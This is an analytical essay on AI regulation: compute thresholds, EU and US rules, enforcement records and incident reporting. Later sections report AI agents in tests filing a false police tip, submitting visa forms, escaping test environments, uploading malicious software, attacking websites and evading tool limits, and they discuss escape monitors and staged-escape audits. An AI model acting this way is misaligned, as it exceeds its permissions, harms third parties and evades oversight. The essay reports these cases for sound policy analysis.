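Of the triggers for AI rules, the computing power used to train a model comes closest to measuring hazard. Heim and Koessler argue for this trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, while there is still time to prepare. Auditors can check the estimate against chip counts and cloud bills. Training above the threshold is so expensive that almost all businesses and universities are exempt. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds only as a first filter, to identify models that regulators should then examine more closely.

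Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the EU's threshold for three reasons. Risk also depends on a model's design, training and use. Models below the threshold can be as dangerous as larger ones and can outperform them. The threshold was also partly political, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

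The second objection is easy to check with DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. It then used fairly little extra computing to turn V3 into R1, which rivalled the best American reasoning models of early 2025. A trigger based only on computing power would have missed R1 at either threshold.

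A fixed computing threshold also covers less hazard over time. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The laws in California, New York and South Korea would not cover the developer of this equally capable model. The European Commission can partly remedy this in the EU by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

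French and German lobbying may well have moved the EU's compute threshold, but the objection is weakened by the fact that the threshold is still a tenth of the American and Korean ones, and therefore stricter.

The federal government once had a trigger that followed hazard more closely. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The lower threshold makes sense only as a response to what those models can do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the laws in the table has a similar provision.

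Computing-power thresholds are evidence against the visibility account, because the public can't see how much computing power went into a model. They are much weaker evidence that the rules track hazard rather than enforceability, because the figure is so easy to check.

### Revenue, listed uses and public reach

Revenue is a poor measure of hazard. A start-up funded by investors could train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals' while earning almost nothing. California still requires such a developer to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework. Lawmakers can reasonably defend using revenue, because a large company can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and probably has more users exposed to its mistakes. But revenue mainly measures who can afford the rules, and officials can check it in a company's accounts.

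Lists of uses track hazard better, but only roughly. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Like Novelli and colleagues, Ebers objects to classifying systems this way and gives examples. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a database can be classed as high-risk because of the field it serves, and the company must document why it should be exempt. Yet a care robot that talks to elderly patients can avoid that classification because it may not count as a medical device.

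Ebers also objects that the AI Act ignores benefits, whereas EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. An accurate but opaque diagnostic program might therefore pass under medical device law and fail under the AI Act. The Commission had little evidence for its list of categories. It admitted in 2021 that robust data on harm from AI were scarce, and Ebers concludes that the categories were a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

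The industry association CCIA Europe supported his research, though he says the views are his own. His complaint about evidence is strong, but his complaint that the Act leaves out killer robots and self-driving cars is weaker, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states and separate laws cover vehicles.

The deeper disagreement is about where the hazard lies. Ebers thinks genuine risk-based law regulates applications and stays neutral about technology, so he sees the duties on general-purpose models as a departure from it. His approach suits hiring software, which can only do harm when somebody uses it to hire, but it poorly suits a model that would help any user make a weapon, because the dangerous ability exists before anyone chooses an application. He is right that nobody can confidently calculate the probability of such a disaster, but regulators can treat the size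 of the hazard as uncertain without ignoring it.

Lists of uses are also hard to apply. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems. In that study, 18% of the systems were high-risk, 42% were low-risk, and the classification of the remaining 40% was unclear. If lawmakers had cared only about enforceability, they would probably have chosen a clearer trigger.

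Public reach is the main trigger in China, where a company that offers generative AI to the public must follow rules on training data, user protection and content. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register. Reach is a fair measure of exposure, since a mistake in a popular chatbot can affect millions. The Chinese government also regards unwelcome political content as a serious danger in itself. But a company can train and use a far more capable model internally without meeting the trigger. Of the seven jurisdictions, China's rules fit the visibility account best.

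### Exemptions and fines

Military exemptions are the clearest case of rules that do not follow hazard. The EU and South Korea both exempt defence and national security from their AI rules, though AI may do the most damage there. The usual justification is that other authorities control those uses. That may be true, but their rules are often secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they are stricter.

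The treatment of open models, which anyone can download, fits hazard better. The EU exempts their developers from some paperwork unless the model counts as one of the most capable, which is sensible because release is irreversible. The rules on internal use are mixed. SB 53 covers models that large developers use internally, but the EU's text is unclear about whether it covers a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory.

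Maximum fines vary far more than duties do. The next table shows the fines for a developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2026.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU: selling a banned system | $4.8 billion | 26 days |
| EU: failing to test one of the most capable models | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| EU: failing to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
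| New York: repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| California: one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| South Korea: one violation | about $20,000 | 9 seconds |

The EU sets the same maximum fine for failing to disclose that users are talking to a chatbot as for failing to test a frontier model, so the maximums do not rank these breaches by hazard. Actual fines should still depend on how serious a breach is, and a court or regulator that used the full range could make them follow hazard. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

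The American figures are a bigger problem. By Becker's reasoning, a safety failure concealed inside a laboratory should carry a harsh penalty because it is very hard to detect. If California discovered one such failure in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The highest informal estimate of a year's paperwork costs under an earlier version of New York's law was $560,000, so a company that cared only about fines would save money by skipping the paperwork. In practice, companies also fear lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, which probably matter more to them than these fines.

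### Europe bans one thing and postpones another

The European Parliament (2026) approved the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act on 16 June. These changes are a useful test because they tightened one part of the Act and relaxed another.

The amendment also tightens the rules on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures, so the ban can cover general image generators as well as specialist apps. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment took effect.

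The relaxation applies to the high-risk tier. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the rules are delayed by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave practical reasons: technical standards were late, and some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the duties. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how, at a much higher cost than planned. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which list the final law's official reasons, also refer to the experience gained from applying the Act so far. The case for the ban rests on the victims' dignity and privacy and on the protection of children.

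These reasons are plausible and fit well with an explanation based on enforceability. A regulator doesn't need a technical standard to test whether an app undresses people in photographs, but judging whether a hiring program has adequate risk management is much harder without one.

Publicity best explains the timing of the ban, which would have been just as easy to enforce in 2024. An app called DeepNude was already producing sexualised images of real people in 2019, but neither the AI Act as adopted in 2024 nor the Commission's 2025 proposal banned them. Lawmakers added the ban in 2026, after users of X had made such images with its chatbot, Grok, and regulators in Brussels, London and Dublin had opened investigations. Grok also increased exposure to the hazard by giving a huge audience the ability to make these images, so a regulator unmoved by publicity would have responded too.

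The amendment is weaker evidence about catastrophic hazards because it left the duties on the most capable models in force, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August. The amendment postponed rules for the middle of the EU's risk scale, where the harms are usually neither spectacular nor catastrophic.

### The White House accord

The United States took a different approach with frontier developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title does not limit the accord to extremely capable systems.

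Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

The accord has no legal trigger, since a company is covered only if it signs. The list of signatories still follows hazard fairly well, because it includes the leading American developers. But it omits every Chinese developer, although Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 put the best Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American models. The commitments also point towards hazard, because a government that cared only about visible harm would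 have had little reason to ask for safety teams and auditors, who work inside companies and out of public view.

The accord sets no fine for a company that breaks its promise, though the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. Its timing is also ambiguous. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers had each described AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems or people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. These reports were both news and new evidence about the hazard, so the agreement two months later could have been a response to either.

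### A scale for eight jurisdictions

Researchers published two broader comparisons in August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues cover the EU, the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea. They propose scoring all of a government's AI policies together, because a country's most famous law may not be representative of the rest.

The scale runs from 1 to 5. A policy area scores 1 if no provision exists, 2 if the government only mentions the issue, 3 for a partial provision, 4 for a clear one and 5 for one that is fully specified. The scale has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights and economic benefit. An evaluator who can't find or translate the documents marks the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

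The paper has not yet produced results with this method. Its only scores are an example on legal force, which gives the EU and South Korea 5 for binding statutes and Singapore 2 for detailed but voluntary guidance. South Korea gets the same score as the EU even though its maximum fine is about $20,000. The scale rates enforcement separately, so a full assessment could reflect this difference, but someone quoting the legal-force score alone would be badly misled.

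Averages can also mislead. Each category counts for 20% of the total, so a country that scores 1 on safety and 4 on everything else averages 3.4, the same as one that scores 5 on safety and 3 on everything else. Someone worried about catastrophic potential would see these two countries as opposites. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore recommend reading the category scores before the total. They also suggest that evaluators score separately and measure how far they agree.

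Comparing countries by their written documents also gives higher scores to those that govern by statute. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", yet such guidance would presumably score 2 on the legal-force scale.

### Rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. They read laws, guidance and strategies published up to 30 July 2026, and searched 101 documents for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a thorough search found nothing, which most trackers of AI law leave out.

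| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Provisions on evaluation | 136 |
| Of these, in binding law | 6 |
| Of these, binding on whoever built the model | 2 |
| Evaluation provisions that allow self-assessment | 90 |
| Absolute prohibitions with no means of detecting a breach | 27 of 39 |

The two binding duties on developers are in the EU and South Korea. These are also the only two of the 20 jurisdictions that use a capability threshold or let officials designate a model. In the other jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, the rules cover a model if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content.

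Prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They rarely mention help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI that escapes human control. Only two provisions in the collection call for "uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. These tests come closest to measuring the hazard of weapons assistance directly.

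Existing institutions seem to explain much of this. Four in five of the responsible bodies predate the regulation of general-purpose AI, and most binding duties fall on companies those bodies already supervised, such as banks and online services. At least for countries that import their AI, this is much stronger support for Franklin's claim that rules follow institutional capability than the scoring of 21 documents provided.

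Other features of these countries could produce the same pattern. A country with no frontier developer has little power over how companies train models abroad, so duties on model-builders might achieve little even if the hazard is large. It may make more sense for Kenya to regulate the use of a foreign model than its training. This is the problem of industrial composition again, and the study can't resolve it without including the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

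The counts have other limitations. Schwab and colleagues usually created one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline yields more provisions than a short, strict law. They left out defence and national security, which may contain some of the rules on weapons. They also based their definitions partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete. When they removed 12 documents that defined only generative AI, the main pattern became slightly stronger.

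More than two-thirds of absolute prohibitions name no way to discover a breach, a larger share than among conditional bans, so strict wording doesn't guarantee strict control. Absolute prohibitions tend to be in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints from victims. This can work for a fake nude, because the person in the picture may find it and complain, but not for a model that has learned to evade its developer's controls, because no victim would know about it until the harm was done.

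## Enforcement records: which AI harms regulators act on

Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants, and to publish the results. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the department responsible for enforcing the rule had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

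Enforcement can weaken while the law stays the same. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused the company Rytr of selling a tool that wrote fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its settlement with Rytr, though Congress had not changed the underlying statute.

Researchers can measure enforcement by counting inspections, investigations and fines, by dividing a regulator's staff by the number of firms it oversees, or by timing how long it takes to act after an incident. Each measure has limits. In a count of inspections, a ten-minute website check carries the same weight as a month inside a laboratory. Counts of investigations are incomplete because regulators often keep them secret unless they end in a case. Fines are larger where more money is at stake, which distorted the ranking of American agencies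 by fines on large companies. The public record for AI consists almost entirely of investigations, orders and fines, because hardly any regulators carry out routine inspections.

### Twenty cases

The table lists 20 prominent cases from February 2023 to October 2026. "General" law means a statute that does not single out AI, such as data protection or consumer protection law. The last column shows how the problem first became known, which is a judgement when several people noticed at about the same time.

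| Date | Authority and target | Harm | Law | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Italy blocks Replika, a companion chatbot | Unsuitable chats with children | General | Press |
| Mar 2023 | Italy restricts ChatGPT | Privacy | General | Users |
| Jul 2023 | South Korea fines OpenAI | Privacy (late notice of a leak) | General | Users |
| Aug 2023 | Apple removes over 100 AI apps in China | Unlicensed chatbots | AI-specific | App store check |
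| Aug 2023 | US employment agency settles with iTutorGroup | Software that rejected older applicants | General | Rejected applicant |
| Dec 2023 | FTC bars Rite Aid from using face recognition | Shoppers wrongly flagged as thieves | General | Press |
| Mar 2024 | US securities regulator fines Delphia | False claim to use AI | General | Inspection |
| Jul 2024 | Texas settles with Meta | Face recognition without consent | General | Users |
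| Sep 2024 | Netherlands fines Clearview AI | Face database without consent | General | Press |
| Sep 2024 | Texas settles with Pieces Technologies | Exaggerated accuracy of hospital software | General | Advertising |
| Sep 2024 | FTC acts against DoNotPay and four others | False or deceptive AI products | General | Advertising |
| Nov 2024 | FTC settles with Evolv | Exaggerated claims for weapon scanners | General | Press |
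| Jan 2025 | Italy blocks DeepSeek | Privacy | General | Consumer group |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | China acts against 3,500 AI products | Unregistered services and misuse | AI-specific | Official search |
| Jul 2025 | Massachusetts settles with Earnest | Biased student lending | General | Not public |
| Oct 2025 | Italy blocks Clothoff | Fake nudes | General | Press |
| Jan 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Harm to children | General | Users' families |
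| Jan 2026 | EU investigates X over Grok | Fake nudes | General | Victims |
| Oct 2026 | State attorneys general sue OpenAI | Misleading claims about chatbot safety | General | Users |
| Oct 2026 | FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | AI agents acting outside their developers' control | General | Companies |

Five of the 20 cases are mainly about privacy, four about false claims for a product, three about chatbots that harm or mislead their users, and three about biased or mistaken decisions. Two concern fake nudes and two unregistered services.

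One enforcement record concerns catastrophic potential, but only in part. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The FTC sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, but also marketing materials and privacy policies, because its authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

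Eighteen of the 20 cases rested on general law. The two exceptions are both Chinese and concern services offered to the public. In 2023, Apple removed the chatbots shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits. In the 2025 campaign, officials removed tools for making fake nudes as well as unregistered services.

Users, victims or a consumer group brought eight cases to light, and reporters brought five. Officials or an app store found three through their own checks, and the company's own advertising revealed the problem in two. The origin of one case is not public. The remaining case is the FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic, where much of the evidence came from the companies.

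This list includes only publicised cases, so it makes enforcement look more visible than it is. It also has few cases from China, where local offices publish few decisions. Even so, the difference in payments is large. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in photographs, while no developer appears to have paid anything over a catastrophic risk.

### Other explanations for the missing cases

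Regulators have had little time to bring cases under the newest laws. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Older cases suggest that the lack of enforcement so far means little. Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in 2020, and the FTC acted more than three years later. Suppose that public action follows a breach after three years on average, with a constant chance each month. A company that broke SB 53 on its first day would have had only a 26% chance of facing public action by December 2026. For the EU's four months, the chance is about 11%. The absence of cases would therefore be unsurprising even if regulators cared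 only about catastrophic harm.

There has been at least one public allegation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The group could make the accusation because SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, which outsiders can compare with their conduct.

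But novelty can't explain everything, since regulators with the right powers can move fast. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after a leak exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, and it blocked DeepSeek within days of the app reaching the top of the download charts. It relied on privacy law that had been in force since 2018, and no jurisdiction had an equivalent general statute for dangerous capabilities.

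No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, which explains the lack of lawsuits over mass deaths. It less fully explains the lack of preventive enforcement, because regulators of other hazardous industries punish poor precautions before anyone is hurt. In 2005, the American nuclear regulator proposed a $5.45 million fine for the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, where acid had eaten into the reactor lid but the lid had held. A frontier developer that ignored its own safety framework could in principle be penalized on the same reasoning.

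The hardest explanation to test is that regulators prevent harm without leaving a public record. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, promised to work cooperatively at first with companies that signed its code of practice. If its staff persuaded a developer to add a safeguard before release, there would be no fine to record. Chinese officials can make a company fix a chatbot before they register it. A count of fines would also miss the American order that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable, a severe intervention. Researchers could distinguish prevention from inactivity only if agencies published how many models they reviewed and how many developers changed something as a result.

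I think how visible a harm was and whether existing law covered it best explain which cases regulators brought over ordinary harms from 2023 to 2025. The record on frontier models is still too short to say much either way.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

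The tip was already in the website's records, but nothing about it identified an AI developer as the sender to the police. The State Department's records also did not show that an AI developer was involved. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and another in May. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had broken into its systems. The department learned of the applications from Anthropic on 8 October.

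Anthropic described these and other events the next day in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

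Those reasons are sensible, but they mean the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of how serious the incidents were, except where an affected organization chose to speak publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

An outside inspector would have had little hope of finding such events by sampling. On the earlier cybersecurity cases, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that four models reached the open internet during tests because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. One uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. If each incident filled a single transcript, an inspector who read 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of them.

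Instead of sampling at random, a regulator could require developers to run searches like Anthropic's, then check how well the searches work and inspect what they flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes tools that could support this, including a classifier that alerts a human after blocking a model that aggressively tries to escape a test environment. But the company owns these tools and decides whether to search.

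### What companies have to report

SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the police tip. The events that trigger a report mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade controls in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said an incident fell below the threshold even though OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

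Reporting deadlines have a similar gap. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm, but these periods generally begin when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. Anthropic discovered the events on government sites in late September. Most of the 81 days in Philadelphia had passed before any such period would have begun, and for a company that never searched its transcripts, it might never begin.

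After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that its statement leaves enforcement mechanisms and penalties unclear.

Companies also have a reason to look less carefully for safety incidents. Anthropic searched for incidents, found some and published them. Within three weeks, on the day the company began pitching its shares to investors, its executives faced demands for testimony. The FTC had started its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so the October disclosure did not cause it. A rival's lawyers could still conclude that finding fewer incidents is safer for their company.

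Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report. An AI version would need limits, since a developer that knowingly skipped a safeguard should not be able to avoid a penalty by filing a report.

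The same incentive makes incident counts hard to interpret. If one developer has 100 incidents a year and detects 80, while another has 400 and detects 20, the safer company would report four times as many. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, and an increase could reflect more dangerous models, better detection or more honest companies.

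Regulators can also get information from employees, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection. Governments can also test models themselves, without relying on developers' accounts. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recorded unauthorised actions in its own test runs.

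In September, after alarm over the hacking incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to write new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026). Events that companies disclosed and newspapers reported will probably shape the new rules more than anything companies had to file under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

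### Sending inspectors to the highest risks

Britain has tried harder than most countries to match inspections to risk. The government-commissioned Hampton review of 2005 recommended this for all regulators, and ministers then made it a statutory requirement. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) compares the two fields that Hampton held up as models, workplace safety and food. Both had adopted risk-based inspection, but their legal goals differed. An employer must reduce risk only as far as is reasonably practicable, so even a death at work may involve no offence. A food business has an absolute duty not to sell food that is injurious to health.

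Food inspectors score each business on factors such as the type of food, the number of customers and past compliance, and the score determines when they next visit. They inspect the highest-risk premises every six months, while the lowest-risk may go three years or more with only a questionnaire. This comes fairly close to matching burden to risk. It works because kitchens are cheap to inspect and inspectors can learn from hundreds of thousands of them.

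In 2011 the British government cut planned workplace inspections by about a third. It kept them for construction and other dangerous industries but withdrew them from agriculture, which has one of the highest death rates of any industry, arguing that farm visits were unlikely to be effective. Critics saw this as deregulation, but it could be correct under the total-cost formula if farm inspections prevent very little harm. The claim about effectiveness therefore matters more than the death rate, and the government published little evidence for it.

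Randomised inspections provide better evidence. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that Californian workplaces randomly chosen for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar uninspected workplaces. In a later study of a federal programme, they found that an inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and that the safety regulator could have prevented up to roughly twice as many by using machine learning to choose the sites. Better targeting can therefore prevent many more injuries where injury records are good.

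Targeting fails when the risk score is wrong. England's health care regulator combined many statistics into a score to decide which hospitals to inspect first. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (*BMJ Quality & Safety*, 2017) compared the scores with inspectors' later ratings and found that the scores were not a useful guide to which hospitals would do badly. Britain's financial regulator had judged the bank Northern Rock unlikely to get into trouble and put it on a three-year review cycle, the longest available. In September 2007, Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

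An AI regulator would resemble the financial regulator more than the food inspectors. It would oversee a handful of firms with almost no history of serious accidents, and much of its information would come from the firms themselves. A score based on reported incidents would send inspectors to the companies that search hardest for incidents. Using capability tests instead would make the score harder to distort and a more direct measure of hazard.

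### Staff per regulated firm

The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and about 25 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or about five staff per company. America's nuclear regulator has around 2,800 staff for 94 reactors, or about 30 per reactor, and keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every plant. By contrast, the United States has roughly 1,850 federal and state workplace safety inspectors for some 8 million worksites, or one inspector per 4,300 worksites.

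By this measure, frontier AI is supervised much more closely than a typical workplace, as we would expect if supervision followed hazard. The figure overstates the AI Office's supervision, though, because many of its staff work on research funding, innovation or coordination with national governments instead of examining models. A developer may also release several models in a year, while a reactor changes little in that time.

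Its counterparts elsewhere have expertise or legal power, but rarely both. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but cannot issue fines. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the emergency services office that receives the reports was set up to handle wildfires and earthquakes. The FTC can sue, but had only about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025 to police unfair practices and mergers across most of the American economy.

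### Measuring results instead of activity

Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what a regulator does, how firms respond, and what happens to the underlying problem. He argues that the best indicators nearly always measure the problem itself. For AI, most published indices measure only what regulators do, by counting laws and strategies.

Some proposals would adapt the approach of the Basel accords, which turned the vague aim that banks should be safe into capital ratios that auditors can check. One candidate is severity-weighted harm:

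harm index = sum over incidents of (severity weight) ÷ hours of use

Suppose a chatbot is used for 10 million hours in a month. In that time, it gives 200 people mildly harmful advice, weighted 1 each, and contributes to two serious injuries, weighted 100 each. The index is 400 ÷ 10 million, or 40 per million hours. A regulator could track this index over time and compare it across products, which would be much better than counting laws.

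The index would barely measure catastrophic potential. A model that could help somebody start a pandemic would score zero until it did. The index also depends on who reports, so a company could improve its score by investigating fewer complaints.

Speed is easier to measure. The useful intervals are from incident to discovery, from discovery to notifying the regulator, and from notification to decision. In Philadelphia, discovery took more than two months and notification another one to two weeks, so a rule that only shortened reporting deadlines would have addressed the smaller part of the delay. But an agency judged on how fast it investigates would have a reason to prefer simple cases, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

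Covert tests, like those used in airport security, can measure readiness without waiting for a disaster or relying on companies to report honestly. In 2015, news leaked that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI regulator could run a similar test by arranging with a few people inside each company to stage a harmless escape by an AI model from a test environment. It would then record whether the company's monitors noticed, how long that took, and whether the company reported the escape. Ten such exercises a year at each large developer would measure readiness for a serious incident better than a count of fines.
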